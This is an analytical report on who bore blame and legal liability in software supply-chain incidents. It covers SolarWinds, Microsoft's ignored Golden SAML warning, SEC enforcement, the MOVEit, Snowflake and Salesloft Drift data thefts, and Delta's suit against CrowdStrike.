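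At least four parties could therefore be blamed. SolarWinds delivered the malicious code, and Microsoft designed a login system that let an intruder move from an office server into the cloud. Many customers let Orion communicate freely with the internet. The Russian state planned and carried out the operation, but no victim could realistically collect damages from it. In 2019, a federal judge dismissed the Democratic National Committee's suit against Russia over the hacking of its emails because foreign states are generally immune from such claims. The United States imposed sanctions on Russia in April 2021, but these did not compensate the victims. Russia's responsibility resembled an orphan share, and the companies and agencies it had attacked were left to argue over the rest of the blame.

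### The hearings of February 2021

Executives from SolarWinds, Microsoft and FireEye testified at two congressional hearings in one week. CrowdStrike, a security company SolarWinds had hired to investigate the breach, also testified in the Senate.

FireEye received the most praise. Itself a victim, it assigned almost 100 people to the investigation. After exhausting every other lead, they took apart the Orion update, examining 3,500 executable files and more than a million lines of low-level code. No law required FireEye to announce what it found, and Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, wondered whether the country would "still be in the dark" if it had kept quiet. The company had some commercial reason to speak, since it sells breach investigations and had found what everyone else had missed. But it also had to admit that intruders had stolen the tools it uses to test its clients'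 defences.

Senators invited Amazon to the hearing because the intruders had used its infrastructure, but it declined. Senator Marco Rubio remarked that it was apparently "too busy", and Senator John Cornyn complained that its absence denied the committee a more complete picture. Amazon's records could have helped investigators identify the organisations that the intruders' rented servers had contacted, although renting servers to a disguised spy does not by itself make a provider careless. Amazon had briefed the committee separately, so its absence mainly spared it from answering questions in public.

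SolarWinds faced the hardest questions. Representative Rashida Tlaib asked about press reports that some of its servers had used passwords such as "solarwinds123", and about former employees who had considered a major breach inevitable. Kevin Thompson, chief executive until the end of 2020, answered that the password "related to a mistake an intern made", according to a summary by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021). The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that he blamed the intern. Even if an intern did choose the password, more senior people decided what it protected and whether anyone checked for weak ones. No published investigation has connected the password to the tampering with Orion, so it is better evidence of the company's security habits than of how the attack happened.

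Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who took over as chief executive in January 2021, objected to the name "SolarWinds hack", warning that it might give other software companies a false sense of security. The intruders had altered the build process with a tool SolarWinds called Sunspot, which could work at many of those companies too. This argument suited SolarWinds, which looks less careless if anyone could have been the victim. But the company had also published its findings on Sunspot so that other firms could look for it, which counts as learning whatever the motive.

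Senator Ron Wyden focused on the customers' role. The malicious code was nearly harmless until it contacted the intruders, and Ramakrishna confirmed that Orion did not need an internet connection to do its regular work. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the code there could not reach the intruders. In a letter to Wyden that June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralised the code. CISA had seen this work at some organisations, but added that it might not be practical for every agency. The customers thus had a simple precaution against this code, though it would not have helped the victims whom the intruders reached with stolen passwords.

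The sharpest criticism of Microsoft came from George Kurtz, chief executive of its competitor CrowdStrike. He told senators that the intruders had exploited "systemic weaknesses in the Windows authentication architecture" and noted that researchers had documented Golden SAML in 2017. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that the intruders had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. He said that every break-in Microsoft had seen had started on a customer's own premises, and concluded that more customers should move to the cloud. He also listed five precautions, some involving Microsoft's own security products, and said that an organisation that had taken all five would probably have suffered almost no damage.

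Smith's denial depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Engineers often use the word for a flaw that lets someone do what a system's design forbids. AD FS worked as designed, since it produced statements that cloud services would trust if they carried the right signature. Amazon could have said much the same about its metadata service, which gave credentials to any program on the server that requested them. In both cases, the customer's security had to fail first, and the provider's design then made the failure far more damaging. That definition doesn't settle whether the provider should have changed the design or at least warned people about it.

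None of the companies could see the whole attack. Smith said that only the attacker knew everything it had done, while Microsoft, SolarWinds, FireEye and CrowdStrike each had "slices". Contracts made this worse by limiting what companies could share. The chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee complained that restrictions in federal agencies' own contracts prevented the witnesses from discussing malicious activity on an agency's network with him, or even with CISA, the government's security agency.

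Smith and Mandia both supported requiring companies to notify the government of attacks and giving them some protection from liability. Mandia wanted the notices to be confidential, because a company may have useful evidence on the first day but need three months to learn what it has lost. Cornyn argued that the law should stop treating "the victim as the offender". In March 2022, Congress passed a law directing CISA to require such reports from operators of critical infrastructure and, in exchange, barring their use as evidence in lawsuits. Companies share facts early without giving up any of their legal defences.

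### The warning inside Microsoft

In June 2024, ProPublica reported that a Microsoft employee had warned the company about the AD FS weakness years before the Russian campaign. The employee, Andrew Harris, worked on a team that responded to attacks on Microsoft's most sensitive customers. He said he found the problem after investigating a 2016 breach at a large technology company. Microsoft's Security Response Center, the group that decides which reported flaws need fixing, declined to act. Its staff argued that an intruder would first need access to a customer's own server, and that this was the "security boundary" that mattered. Former employees said the term had no formal definition at the time.

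Andrew Harris then proposed to the managers of Microsoft's login products that the company tell customers to switch off "seamless" single sign-on, the feature that let employees reach both office and cloud programs with one login. He said everyone agreed the problem was serious, but nobody wanted to move quickly. By his account, product manager Mark Morowczynski objected that a warning would alert attackers and that the change would alienate the federal government, whose employees would no longer have been able to use their smart cards to log in to the cloud. Morowczynski also allegedly said that a public warning could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract, and that Microsoft would lose an advantage over its rival Okta if users needed an extra login.

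Some of these objections had merit. A fix that breaks the government's required login cards causes real problems, and publicity can help attackers. But the concern about publicity became much weaker in late 2017, when the security company CyberArk published a description of the technique and code demonstrating it. Attackers could now read about the weakness, so Microsoft's silence mainly kept the information from customers who did not follow security research. Andrew Harris said he raised the matter again and got the same answer. He also warned Matthew Fraser, a senior technology official at the New York Police Department, which then switched the feature off. Fraser confirmed the meeting. This is only one customer, but it shows that a warning could have been useful even while Microsoft had no permanent repair.

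Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment of the issue had been reviewed several times and was "aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk's experience partly supports the claim of consensus. Before publication, its researchers described the weakness to about ten colleagues at other companies, who asked what the big deal was. Smith had told the Senate in writing that Microsoft's security staff learned of Golden SAML in 2017, when everyone else did. That is hard to reconcile with Andrew Harris's account, although Smith may not have known about the internal reports.

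Most of the story comes from Andrew Harris's memory. He left Microsoft in August 2020 for CrowdStrike, a competitor, and had a personal interest in being recognised for the discovery. But three people who had worked with him remembered him complaining at the time, and he had posted a discreet warning on LinkedIn in 2019. His account of the commercial motives is less well supported, since the two managers he named did not return ProPublica's calls.

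It is also uncertain how much a warning would have prevented. Smith testified that the intruders had used Golden SAML in nine of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified, or 15 percent. If that is right, most of the 60 break-ins would still have been possible if the gap had been closed. But the figure may be too low, because Microsoft could see only the attacks that reached its cloud, and a forged login leaves little trace. It also gives every victim equal weight, although ProPublica reported that those affected by the weakness included the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and senior officials at the Treasury. CISA's acting director told senators that the intruders gained broad access to data by compromising "systems that manage trust and identity", a category that includes forged logins but is broader.

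Soon after the attack became public, Microsoft began recommending that customers switch off the feature Andrew Harris had wanted disabled three years earlier. It later introduced a way to detect forged logins, but only in Sentinel, a security product it sold separately, so customers had to pay extra to find out whether anyone had abused a weakness in a product they had already bought. In 2022, it began offering the long-term alternative that Harris says Morowczynski had mentioned in 2017. These changes made a similar attack less likely, but Microsoft changed its advice so quickly after the attack that the earlier delay is hard to explain on technical grounds alone.

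When members of Congress raised the article at a hearing on the day it appeared, Smith said he had not had a chance to read it. He called it "the classic" tactic of publishing a story on the morning of a hearing to get people talking about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Committee Hearing to Assess Microsoft’s Cybersecurity Shortfalls*. The hearing concerned a later breach by hackers linked to China. A federal review board, which never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, had harshly criticised Microsoft's role in that breach, and Smith's prepared testimony accepted responsibility for every issue in its report, as WFDD's *Whistleblower tells ProPublica about Microsoft's cybersecurity lapses* noted. Microsoft evidently found it harder to dismiss an official finding than a news story based on similar internal evidence.

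### The case against SolarWinds and its security chief

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US laws on what public companies tell investors, brought the main legal action over the attack. On October 30, 2023, it charged SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, with fraud and failures of internal controls (SEC, 2023). The agency had never before sued a security chief for securities fraud. It asked for financial penalties and a ban on Brown serving as an officer or director of a public company.

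The SEC compared SolarWinds' public statements with its private ones. The company's website had a "Security Statement" describing its password rules, its limits on employees' access and its methods for developing secure software. Internally, an engineer had warned in 2018 that the remote access setup was "not very secure". Brown's slides that year said the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable state". In June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, he wrote that it was "very concerning" that the intruder might have been planning to use Orion in larger attacks. SolarWinds' share price fell about 25 percent in the two days after the company disclosed the breach that December.

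In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. *SolarWinds Dismissed*, by Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues at the law firm A&O Shearman, explains his reasoning. He treated the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He also rejected the claims about SolarWinds' December 2020 disclosure, because the company had written it during an investigation and the SEC was judging it with hindsight.

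The claim about accounting controls could have changed US law the most. Public companies must keep internal accounting controls, which include limits on who may use their assets. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' source code and networks were assets, so weak security alone could violate the rule. If the SEC had won, it could have penalised a listed company for poor security even if the company had described that security honestly. Judge Engelmayer dismissed the claim, holding that the law concerns the integrity of financial transactions. He also dismissed a claim that SolarWinds lacked adequate procedures for reporting security incidents to its executives, because two misclassified incidents did not show a systemic failure.

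The judge let the fraud claims based on the Security Statement proceed against both SolarWinds and Brown. The statement made specific assertions about passwords and access that customers and investors could in principle check, and the SEC had alleged that the company's practices were very different. The distinction between a specific claim and a vague boast also matters outside securities law, and states have since sued AI companies over what they said about safety.

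The remaining claims weakened after the parties exchanged evidence. In a 2025 joint statement of facts, the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had implemented practices described in the Security Statement, including password complexity rules, role-based access, and several kinds of security testing. This makes it harder to argue that the company had invented them, though it doesn't show that everyone at SolarWinds always followed the rules. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it.

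Instead, the SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC gave no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion". SolarWinds called the outcome a vindication, according to Smalley's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*. *The SEC Drops First-Ever Cybersecurity Lawsuit Against SolarWinds and its CISO*, by the law firm Patterson Belknap, notes that the agency cited no new evidence or change of policy, and suggests that it may have found the case too risky. Tannenbaum and colleagues emphasise the new administration's narrower enforcement priorities. Both explanations are plausible, but no judge or jury ever decided whether the Security Statement was accurate.

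### Would punishing Brown have made companies more honest?

SolarWinds first responded to the charges by saying they would "put our national security at risk", as quoted by Gately (2023) in *SolarWinds, CISO Facing SEC Charges in Connection with Massive Sunburst Attack*. Security chiefs worried more specifically that the charges would discourage candour. Their job is to find weaknesses and describe them bluntly enough to get money for repairs, and the SEC had built much of its case from documents that did this. If a frank slide can later support a fraud charge against the person who presented it, that person has reason to raise the problem by phone or in softer language. Executives would then learn less about the risks, and anyone investigating a breach would have a less complete record.

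Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, accused SolarWinds and Brown of ignoring repeated warnings while painting "a false picture" of the company's controls. In the SEC's argument, the offence was misleading the public about problems raised in those warnings. Customers cannot inspect a supplier's build process, so they have to rely on what the supplier tells them. Holding an individual responsible may also deter more than fining the company. Shareholders or insurers often bear a company's penalty, while a security chief who could lose a career has a strong reason to refuse to approve a false statement.

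The two arguments conflict less under the July 2024 ruling than they first appear to. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, concluded that security chiefs can still be liable for specific, materially misleading statements about their companies' security. A chief can usually avoid that risk by correcting the public statement or refusing to approve it, without being less candid internally. But a frank memo can still prove that the chief knew the statement was false, so chiefs still have some incentive to write less. Some chiefs will also lack the authority to correct what the marketing department publishes.

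The SEC's later concessions strengthen the candour argument. Out of context, Brown's slides suggested that SolarWinds had almost no security, yet the agency eventually agreed that the company had many of the practices it described. Security staff write about what is broken and rarely about what works. A regulator who treats their complaints as a fair summary of a company's security will overestimate how much the company misled people, and may punish the companies that look hardest for their own faults.

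There is little direct evidence that the case changed what security chiefs wrote. Patterson Belknap says it unnerved them, which is believable but does not show that any stopped documenting problems. Protecting candour is also of limited use if the people who hear a warning have commercial reasons to set it aside and no one outside the company learns of it. Andrew Harris complained to supervisors, product managers and the Security Response Center, apparently without fear of a lawsuit, and Microsoft still did not do what he asked. He told ProPublica that the company had nobody like an inspector general to whom he could take a serious problem.

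### Penalties for the hacked customers

The SEC also pursued four companies whose systems the intruders had entered. Unisys, Avaya and Check Point learned of the intrusions in 2020 and Mimecast in 2021, according to *SEC Targets Cyber Disclosures* (2024). In October 2024, all four agreed to pay civil penalties, listed in National Law Review's *Four Companies Settle Allegations of Deceptive Cyber Disclosures with SEC* (2024). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes the SEC's objections in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*.

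| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described breaches as a general or hypothetical risk after learning of its own |
| Avaya | $1 million | Disclosed a breach but left out important details |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Kept its general warnings about breaches after learning of its own |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Disclosed a breach but left out important details |

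The SEC said that each company had "negligently minimized" the incident and that such conduct could "further victimize" shareholders, according to Password Protected's *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024). The criticism is partly fair, because an investor who reads that a company "could" suffer a breach will reasonably assume that it does not already know of one. Prior knowledge of a breach also distinguishes the cases against Unisys and Check Point from most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, which concerned warnings the company issued before it discovered the attack on Orion.

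Avaya and Mimecast are harder cases. The SEC faulted Avaya for disclosing only that intruders had accessed a limited number of emails, when the company knew they had also reached at least 145 shared files. It faulted Mimecast for not describing the kind of code the intruders took or how many encrypted credentials they accessed. Two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the agency of making rules through enforcement and basing the charges on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*.

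The penalties gave companies little reason to reveal more. Avaya, which had told investors about its breach, paid $5,000 more than Check Point, which had offered only general warnings. The comparison is rough because penalties depend on many things besides the wording of a disclosure, but a lawyer advising the next victim could conclude that a partial account is about as risky as a generic one. Three months earlier, Judge Engelmayer had been more forgiving of SolarWinds' first disclosure, reading it in light of what a company can know during an investigation. Since December 2023, SEC rules have required public companies to report material incidents promptly and to describe each year how they manage such risks, which makes silence less attractive.

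SolarWinds' shareholders also filed a class action in Texas, arguing that the company had inflated its share price by misrepresenting its security. They relied partly on the Security Statement and the "solarwinds123" password. The password mattered because it seemed to contradict the company's stated password rules, though nobody had shown that it helped the intruders. In March 2022, the judge allowed the main claims against SolarWinds and Brown to go ahead. Later that year, the company agreed to pay $26 million, which it expected its insurers to cover.

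A second shareholder suit, in Delaware, dealt more directly with whether SolarWinds had protected itself properly. Pension funds tried to hold the company's directors liable to the company for failing to oversee its cybersecurity. A judge dismissed the suit in September 2022 because Delaware law required the funds to show that the directors had acted in bad faith, and poor oversight was not enough. The state's supreme court upheld the dismissal in 2023. If the funds had won, the money would have gone to SolarWinds rather than to the organisations that had installed its update.

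The Texas settlement and the four SEC penalties, about $33 million in total, were all for what companies had told investors. Neither the SEC nor the shareholders asked how much of Unisys's loss SolarWinds should bear, or whether Microsoft should contribute when a forged login had made a break-in worse. To get answers, a customer would have had to sue its suppliers, get past the liability caps common in software licences, and prove what each firm's mistake had cost. Microsoft paid nothing in any of these cases. The agencies and companies that had to remove the intruders from their networks paid for the work themselves, unless a supplier compensated them privately.

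## Breaches through shared suppliers, 2023 to 2025

The intruders behind the SolarWinds attack could have entered thousands of networks through Orion, but they followed up on very few. Criminals who steal data for ransom have less reason to be selective. Between 2023 and 2025, thieves took data from at least 165 organisations through each of three widely used suppliers. The weakness was in the supplier's own code at MOVEit, in how customers logged in at Snowflake, and in a connection between two suppliers' products at Salesloft Drift. These differences shaped what the companies said about each other, but had less effect on whom the victims sued, since they sued both suppliers and customers each time.

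### MOVEit and the flaw in the supplier's code

Progress Software, a Massachusetts company, sells MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files such as payrolls and patient records. In late May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p began exploiting a flaw that Progress did not know about. MOVEit did not properly check some of the input it passed to its database, so an outsider could insert commands that the database would run, an attack called SQL injection. Cl0p used it to get into customers' servers and download their files. Customers could not have fixed the flaw in time because no patch existed. The security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million affected people.

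Progress learned of the attack on the evening of May 28. Three days later, it publicly warned of a vulnerability in its product, told customers to cut MOVEit off from web traffic, and began releasing patches. Its later descriptions are more guarded. In its quarterly report to investors for the period ending in May 2026, it wrote that the thief took data from "various customer-controlled MOVEit Transfer environments". Customers did run the servers, and the wording hints at a defence. Customers that deleted their files after each transfer had less to lose than those that used MOVEit for storage, but only Progress could have corrected the code for everyone.

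Many firms told the people affected that a supplier's software had failed. Often those people had heard of neither the firm nor the supplier. Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary that provides record-keeping services to hospitals, lost data about other organisations' patients. The accounting firm Ernst & Young lost data about Bank of America customers. A patient or account holder might therefore have been two or three contracts away from the company that wrote the faulty code.

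Lawsuits followed against companies at every level, and a judicial panel sent them to Judge Allison Burroughs in Massachusetts. She used a "bellwether" complaint, a set of test claims whose outcome guides the remaining cases. In July 2025, she let negligence claims go ahead against every group of test defendants, according to *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025) by Hagens Berman, a plaintiffs' law firm. Progress emphasises the dismissals, and after a further ruling in January 2026 it told investors that the court had dismissed 23 of the 33 test claims "in whole or in part". The two accounts are compatible because the rest of a partly dismissed claim can still proceed. A single negligence claim could also be worth more than all the other claims combined.

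In February 2026, Judge Burroughs dismissed every MOVEit suit filed before August 15, 2023, the day Cl0p released the data. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026) reports that she did so because those plaintiffs could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach when they sued. She dismissed suits against two financial companies, Franklin Mint Federal Credit Union and Athene, on this ground, and the decision did not depend on how well either company had protected its files.

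Several customers have settled. Nuance agreed to pay $8.5 million to about 1.225 million patients, according to Law360's *Microsoft Unit Agrees to Pay $8.5M In MOVEIt Hack MDL* (2025). Union Bank & Trust of Nebraska agreed to pay $2.4 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nebraska Bank to Pay $2.4 Million to Settle MOVEit Breach Suit* (2026). Bank of America and Ernst & Young took joint responsibility for a $2.5 million settlement covering nearly 200,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of America, Ernst & Young Pay $2.5 Million in MOVEit Case* (2026). How those two will divide the payment is not in the public terms. Progress, rather than any of these four firms, wrote the faulty code, and by the end of May 2026 it had set aside nothing for losses, saying it could not yet estimate them.

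The customers could try to recover some of this money from Progress, but few have gone to court. Three years after the attack, the consolidated litigation included one customer's claim against another defendant and one suit by an insurer seeking to recover what it had paid a policyholder. Software licences commonly limit how much customers can recover. Customers may also be waiting to see whether the plaintiffs can prove that Progress was careless, since that would help establish the customers' own claims.

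Plaintiffs may also doubt how much Progress could pay. The company had $15 million of insurance for the attack, and only $1.1 million of it was left by May 2026, before any settlement or judgment. If all 95 million people received Nuance's average of about $7 each, the total would be about $660 million. Progress earned $43.9 million in the first half of its 2026 financial year, and at that pace the total would equal more than seven years of profit. A bill that large is unlikely, partly because customers are already paying some of it, but the calculation shows why plaintiffs would also want a Microsoft subsidiary and a large bank in the case.

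Progress repaired the flaw within days, found and fixed several similar ones over the following weeks, and started issuing security updates for MOVEit on a regular schedule. Several government inquiries have since closed, and by mid-2026 none had led to an enforcement action. Progress did not expect the private litigation to end before mid-2027.

### Snowflake and the optional second login step

Snowflake rents out cloud databases in which large companies store and analyse customer records. From about April to June 2024, a thief logged in to many of these databases with genuine usernames and passwords. Malware had copied the passwords from the computers of employees and contractors, in some cases years earlier. The accounts did not require a second login step, such as approval on a phone, which would have made most of the stolen passwords useless.

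The thief stole data from at least 165 organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025), and took 560 million customer records from Ticketmaster. Other victims included AT&T and the retailers Neiman Marcus and Advance Auto Parts.

Snowflake at first said it had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its own platform had caused the thefts. It blamed a campaign against users who logged in with only a password. Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, told investors about unauthorised activity in a third party's cloud database, and AT&T referred to a third party's cloud platform. All these statements were true, but no firm mentioned what it had failed to do itself. Snowflake's customers had not protected their accounts with multi-factor authentication. Snowflake had made it optional and had not given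 administrators a simple switch to require it for all their staff, so a customer that wanted to require it had to route logins through a separate identity system.

The resulting lawsuits named both Snowflake and its customers, and went to Judge Brian Morris in Montana. The judicial panel that sent them there noted a common allegation that Snowflake works under a "shared responsibility" model and is "jointly responsible with its corporate clients" for protecting the data (US District Court for the District of Montana, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*). Cloud providers usually cite such models to show which duties are not theirs, but the plaintiffs used the idea to argue that Snowflake had duties of its own, and that people who had never been its customers could enforce them.

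In October 2025, Morris let most of the claims continue. Grande (2025), in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, reported that Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the loan marketplace LendingTree must face negligence and other claims, and that the judge refused to send the disputes to private arbitration. Claims by parents and students from the Los Angeles school district and most claims by financial institutions also survived Snowflake's motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). Like the 2020 ruling against Amazon, these decisions make it harder for a provider to argue that a customer's mistake rules out its own liability, though they don't establish that the provider was careless.

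Customers again settled early. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million. AT&T agreed to pay $177 million for two breaches it had disclosed in 2024, including $28 million for the Snowflake theft. In December 2025, the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) permanently dismissed those plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake at the request of both sides. Morris permanently dismissed the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake the same day.

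As in the Capital One case, the customer paid and the provider was freed from further claims by the same plaintiffs. This also protects the customer from a later demand for contribution by the provider. The dismissal order records no payment by Snowflake, though the company may have paid something privately. Other plaintiffs' claims continued, and the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* shows that new cases were still joining them in mid-2026.

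### Did blaming customers prevent a fix?

Blaming customers does not always stop a supplier from repairing its product. Snowflake blamed its customers but still changed its login settings in stages. In July 2024, it let administrators require a second login step for all their staff. From October, it made that step the default for people using passwords in newly created customer accounts. In December, it announced that it would stop accepting a password alone from anyone by November 2025, though it later moved the final deadline into 2026.

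After the Capital One breach, Amazon had left existing customers to switch to its safer metadata service themselves. Snowflake's plan covered existing accounts as well as new ones, so it would also protect companies that had never looked at the setting, which are the most likely to need protection.

The gradual timetable was justified because many Snowflake accounts belong to programs that fetch data overnight, and a program can't approve a login on a phone. The owners had to switch these accounts to cryptographic keys or another login method before Snowflake could block passwords. A sudden change would have broken thousands of reports and billing systems. But until the last stage took effect, existing customers that did nothing remained exposed to the same attack.

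Snowflake's account of the breach may even have made it harder for the company to avoid a fix. Once it said that password-only logins were the problem, reporters and customers could ask why it allowed them. Amazon had made a fix easier to avoid by arguing that the Capital One intruder could have used other methods. Blaming the customer can therefore help firms learn from a breach if the explanation is specific enough to identify a default that the supplier controls.

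This one case doesn't prove that the public argument over fault led Snowflake to change the default. Large customers were demanding better controls, the plaintiffs were making an issue of the optional setting, and Snowflake needed to reassure companies considering its service. Any of these could have produced the change on its own. Snowflake didn't have to concede anything in court to make the change, and neither had Amazon when it made its own. The case does show that a supplier can fix its product while blaming its customers, though Snowflake might not have fixed the default without the thefts.

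### Salesloft Drift and the connected accounts

Drift, an AI chat product from the sales software company Salesloft, chats with visitors on a company's website and passes their details to the company's sales team. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Drift gained access through OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account on another service without its password. Anyone who holds such a token can use it, even if the account requires a second login step, because the customer completed the login when it approved the connection.

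Between August 8 and 18, 2025, intruders used stolen Drift tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts. They took records and searched them for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*. Tokens stolen from one supplier could therefore lead to break-ins at several others. Salesloft later found that the intruders had got in through an account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, the trade site Security Boulevard reported. They had spent months in the Salesloft and Drift systems before the thefts began.

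Salesloft is the obvious firm to blame because it lost the tokens, but Salesforce's system allowed the intruders to use them from unfamiliar computers. Some customers had given Drift access to more records than a chat product needs, and some had let passwords accumulate in support tickets. The intruders also tried a stolen token at Okta, which sells login software, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Cloudflare manager Evan Johnson had suggested a similar restriction for AWS credentials in 2019. Okta's experience shows that customers could have blocked this attack, but they had to know about the setting and work out which addresses Drift used.

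Salesloft first told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's investigators then found that the theft went further and warned that every token stored in or connected to Drift might be compromised, according to TechNadu's *Salesloft Drift Breach Extends to Other Connected Systems, Salesforce Sued*. Early statements are often wrong because the investigation has barely begun, but this one implied that customers who had connected Drift only to their email didn't need to act. In the first days of a supplier breach, a statement that limits the supplier's blame can also delay customers in protecting themselves.

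Many of the affected Salesloft customers were security companies, and several published their own accounts. Cloudflare, one of the victims, apologised to its customers and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, though it could have blamed only Salesloft. Such an apology carries some legal risk, but customers learn from it whom to hold to account, and a company that sells security has a commercial interest in appearing candid.

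In October 2025, a proposed class action named Salesloft and one of its customers, the property software company AppFolio. Caulder (2025) reported in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* that the suit concerned more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's real estate customers. A tenant who paid rent to a property manager would have had little reason to know about AppFolio, let alone Salesloft.

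A larger group of suits named Salesforce as a defendant. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) counted 14, with co-defendants including the credit bureau TransUnion, Allianz Life and the software company Workday. The suits cover both the Drift breach and a separate campaign that year, in which criminals phoned employees and tricked them into giving a malicious program access to Salesforce. Salesforce has repeatedly said that nobody breached its own protections, an argument similar to Snowflake's.

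A federal judge in San Francisco consolidated 13 of the class actions in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). In May, Salesforce asked the court to dismiss the combined complaint, and the court scheduled a hearing for October 29, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) reports that two Air France customers had already dropped a suit over data the airline had kept with Salesforce.

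Salesforce cut its connection to Drift during the attack, and Salesloft temporarily took Drift offline. In September 2025, Salesforce began blocking most users from connecting programs that their company's administrators had not installed. This new default was useful against the telephone scam, but it would have done little against the Drift thefts, because customers had approved Drift and the intruders were using its genuine tokens.

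### What a liability cap is worth: Delta and CrowdStrike

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike is the clearest example of how a contract can decide who bears a loss, though it involved no intruder. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, a security company, sent customers a defective update to its Falcon software, and more than eight million Windows computers crashed. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, recovered more slowly than other airlines, and sued CrowdStrike that October.

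Delta and CrowdStrike had already argued in public. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said CrowdStrike had offered little beyond free consulting advice, according to Fortune (2024). CrowdStrike replied that its chief executive, George Kurtz, had contacted Bastian personally and heard nothing back. Kurtz had criticised Microsoft's login design before the Senate in 2021, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft were now on the same side. Both blamed the long disruption on Delta's outdated computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

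Delta puts its out-of-pocket losses at about $500 million (Chiem, 2025, *Ga. Judge Trims Delta's IT Outage Suit Against CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike says the contract caps its liability. The Australian outlet 2LT reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expected the court either to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars. With a $5 million cap, Delta would bear 99 percent of its loss even if it won on every question of fault.

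Such a cap can be fair. CrowdStrike sells the same software to thousands of companies, and one bad update can hurt them all at once. If it had to cover all their losses, it would have to charge much more or risk bankruptcy. An airline also knows far better than its supplier what a day of cancelled flights would cost, and can buy insurance or keep backup systems. Delta, a large company with lawyers, accepted the contract. But it had no practical way to inspect how CrowdStrike tested its updates, which weakens the argument for the cap.

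Delta may be able to avoid the cap by proving gross negligence. Georgia law, which governs this case, defines gross negligence as a failure to take even slight care. Georgia courts generally won't let a company use a contract to escape liability for such conduct, because a supplier could then collect its fees while taking no precautions at all. Delta therefore has to prove more than a serious mistake. It alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages.

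In May 2025, in the latest reported ruling on the claims, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove this, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her as finding the allegations sufficient under the "indulgent standards" that apply at this stage.

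CrowdStrike's failure to try the update on a computer before release is strong evidence of ordinary negligence under Learned Hand's formula, since the test would have cost almost nothing compared with the losses from crashing eight million computers. Gross negligence is harder to prove. CrowdStrike's own review of the outage found that it checked such updates automatically, but a fault in the checking program let this one through. A jury could regard the faulty check as slight care, which would rule out gross negligence. It could also decide that a company whose software can disable an airline takes no real care if it never tries an update on an actual machine.

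Georgia's economic loss rule, which usually stops a party to a contract from suing for negligence over purely financial losses, is another obstacle for Delta. In CrowdStrike's reading of the ruling, the gross negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. The judge reportedly warned that courts rarely find such a relationship between businesses dealing at arm's length. She also let Delta pursue a claim that CrowdStrike had trespassed on its computers by installing an unauthorised back door.

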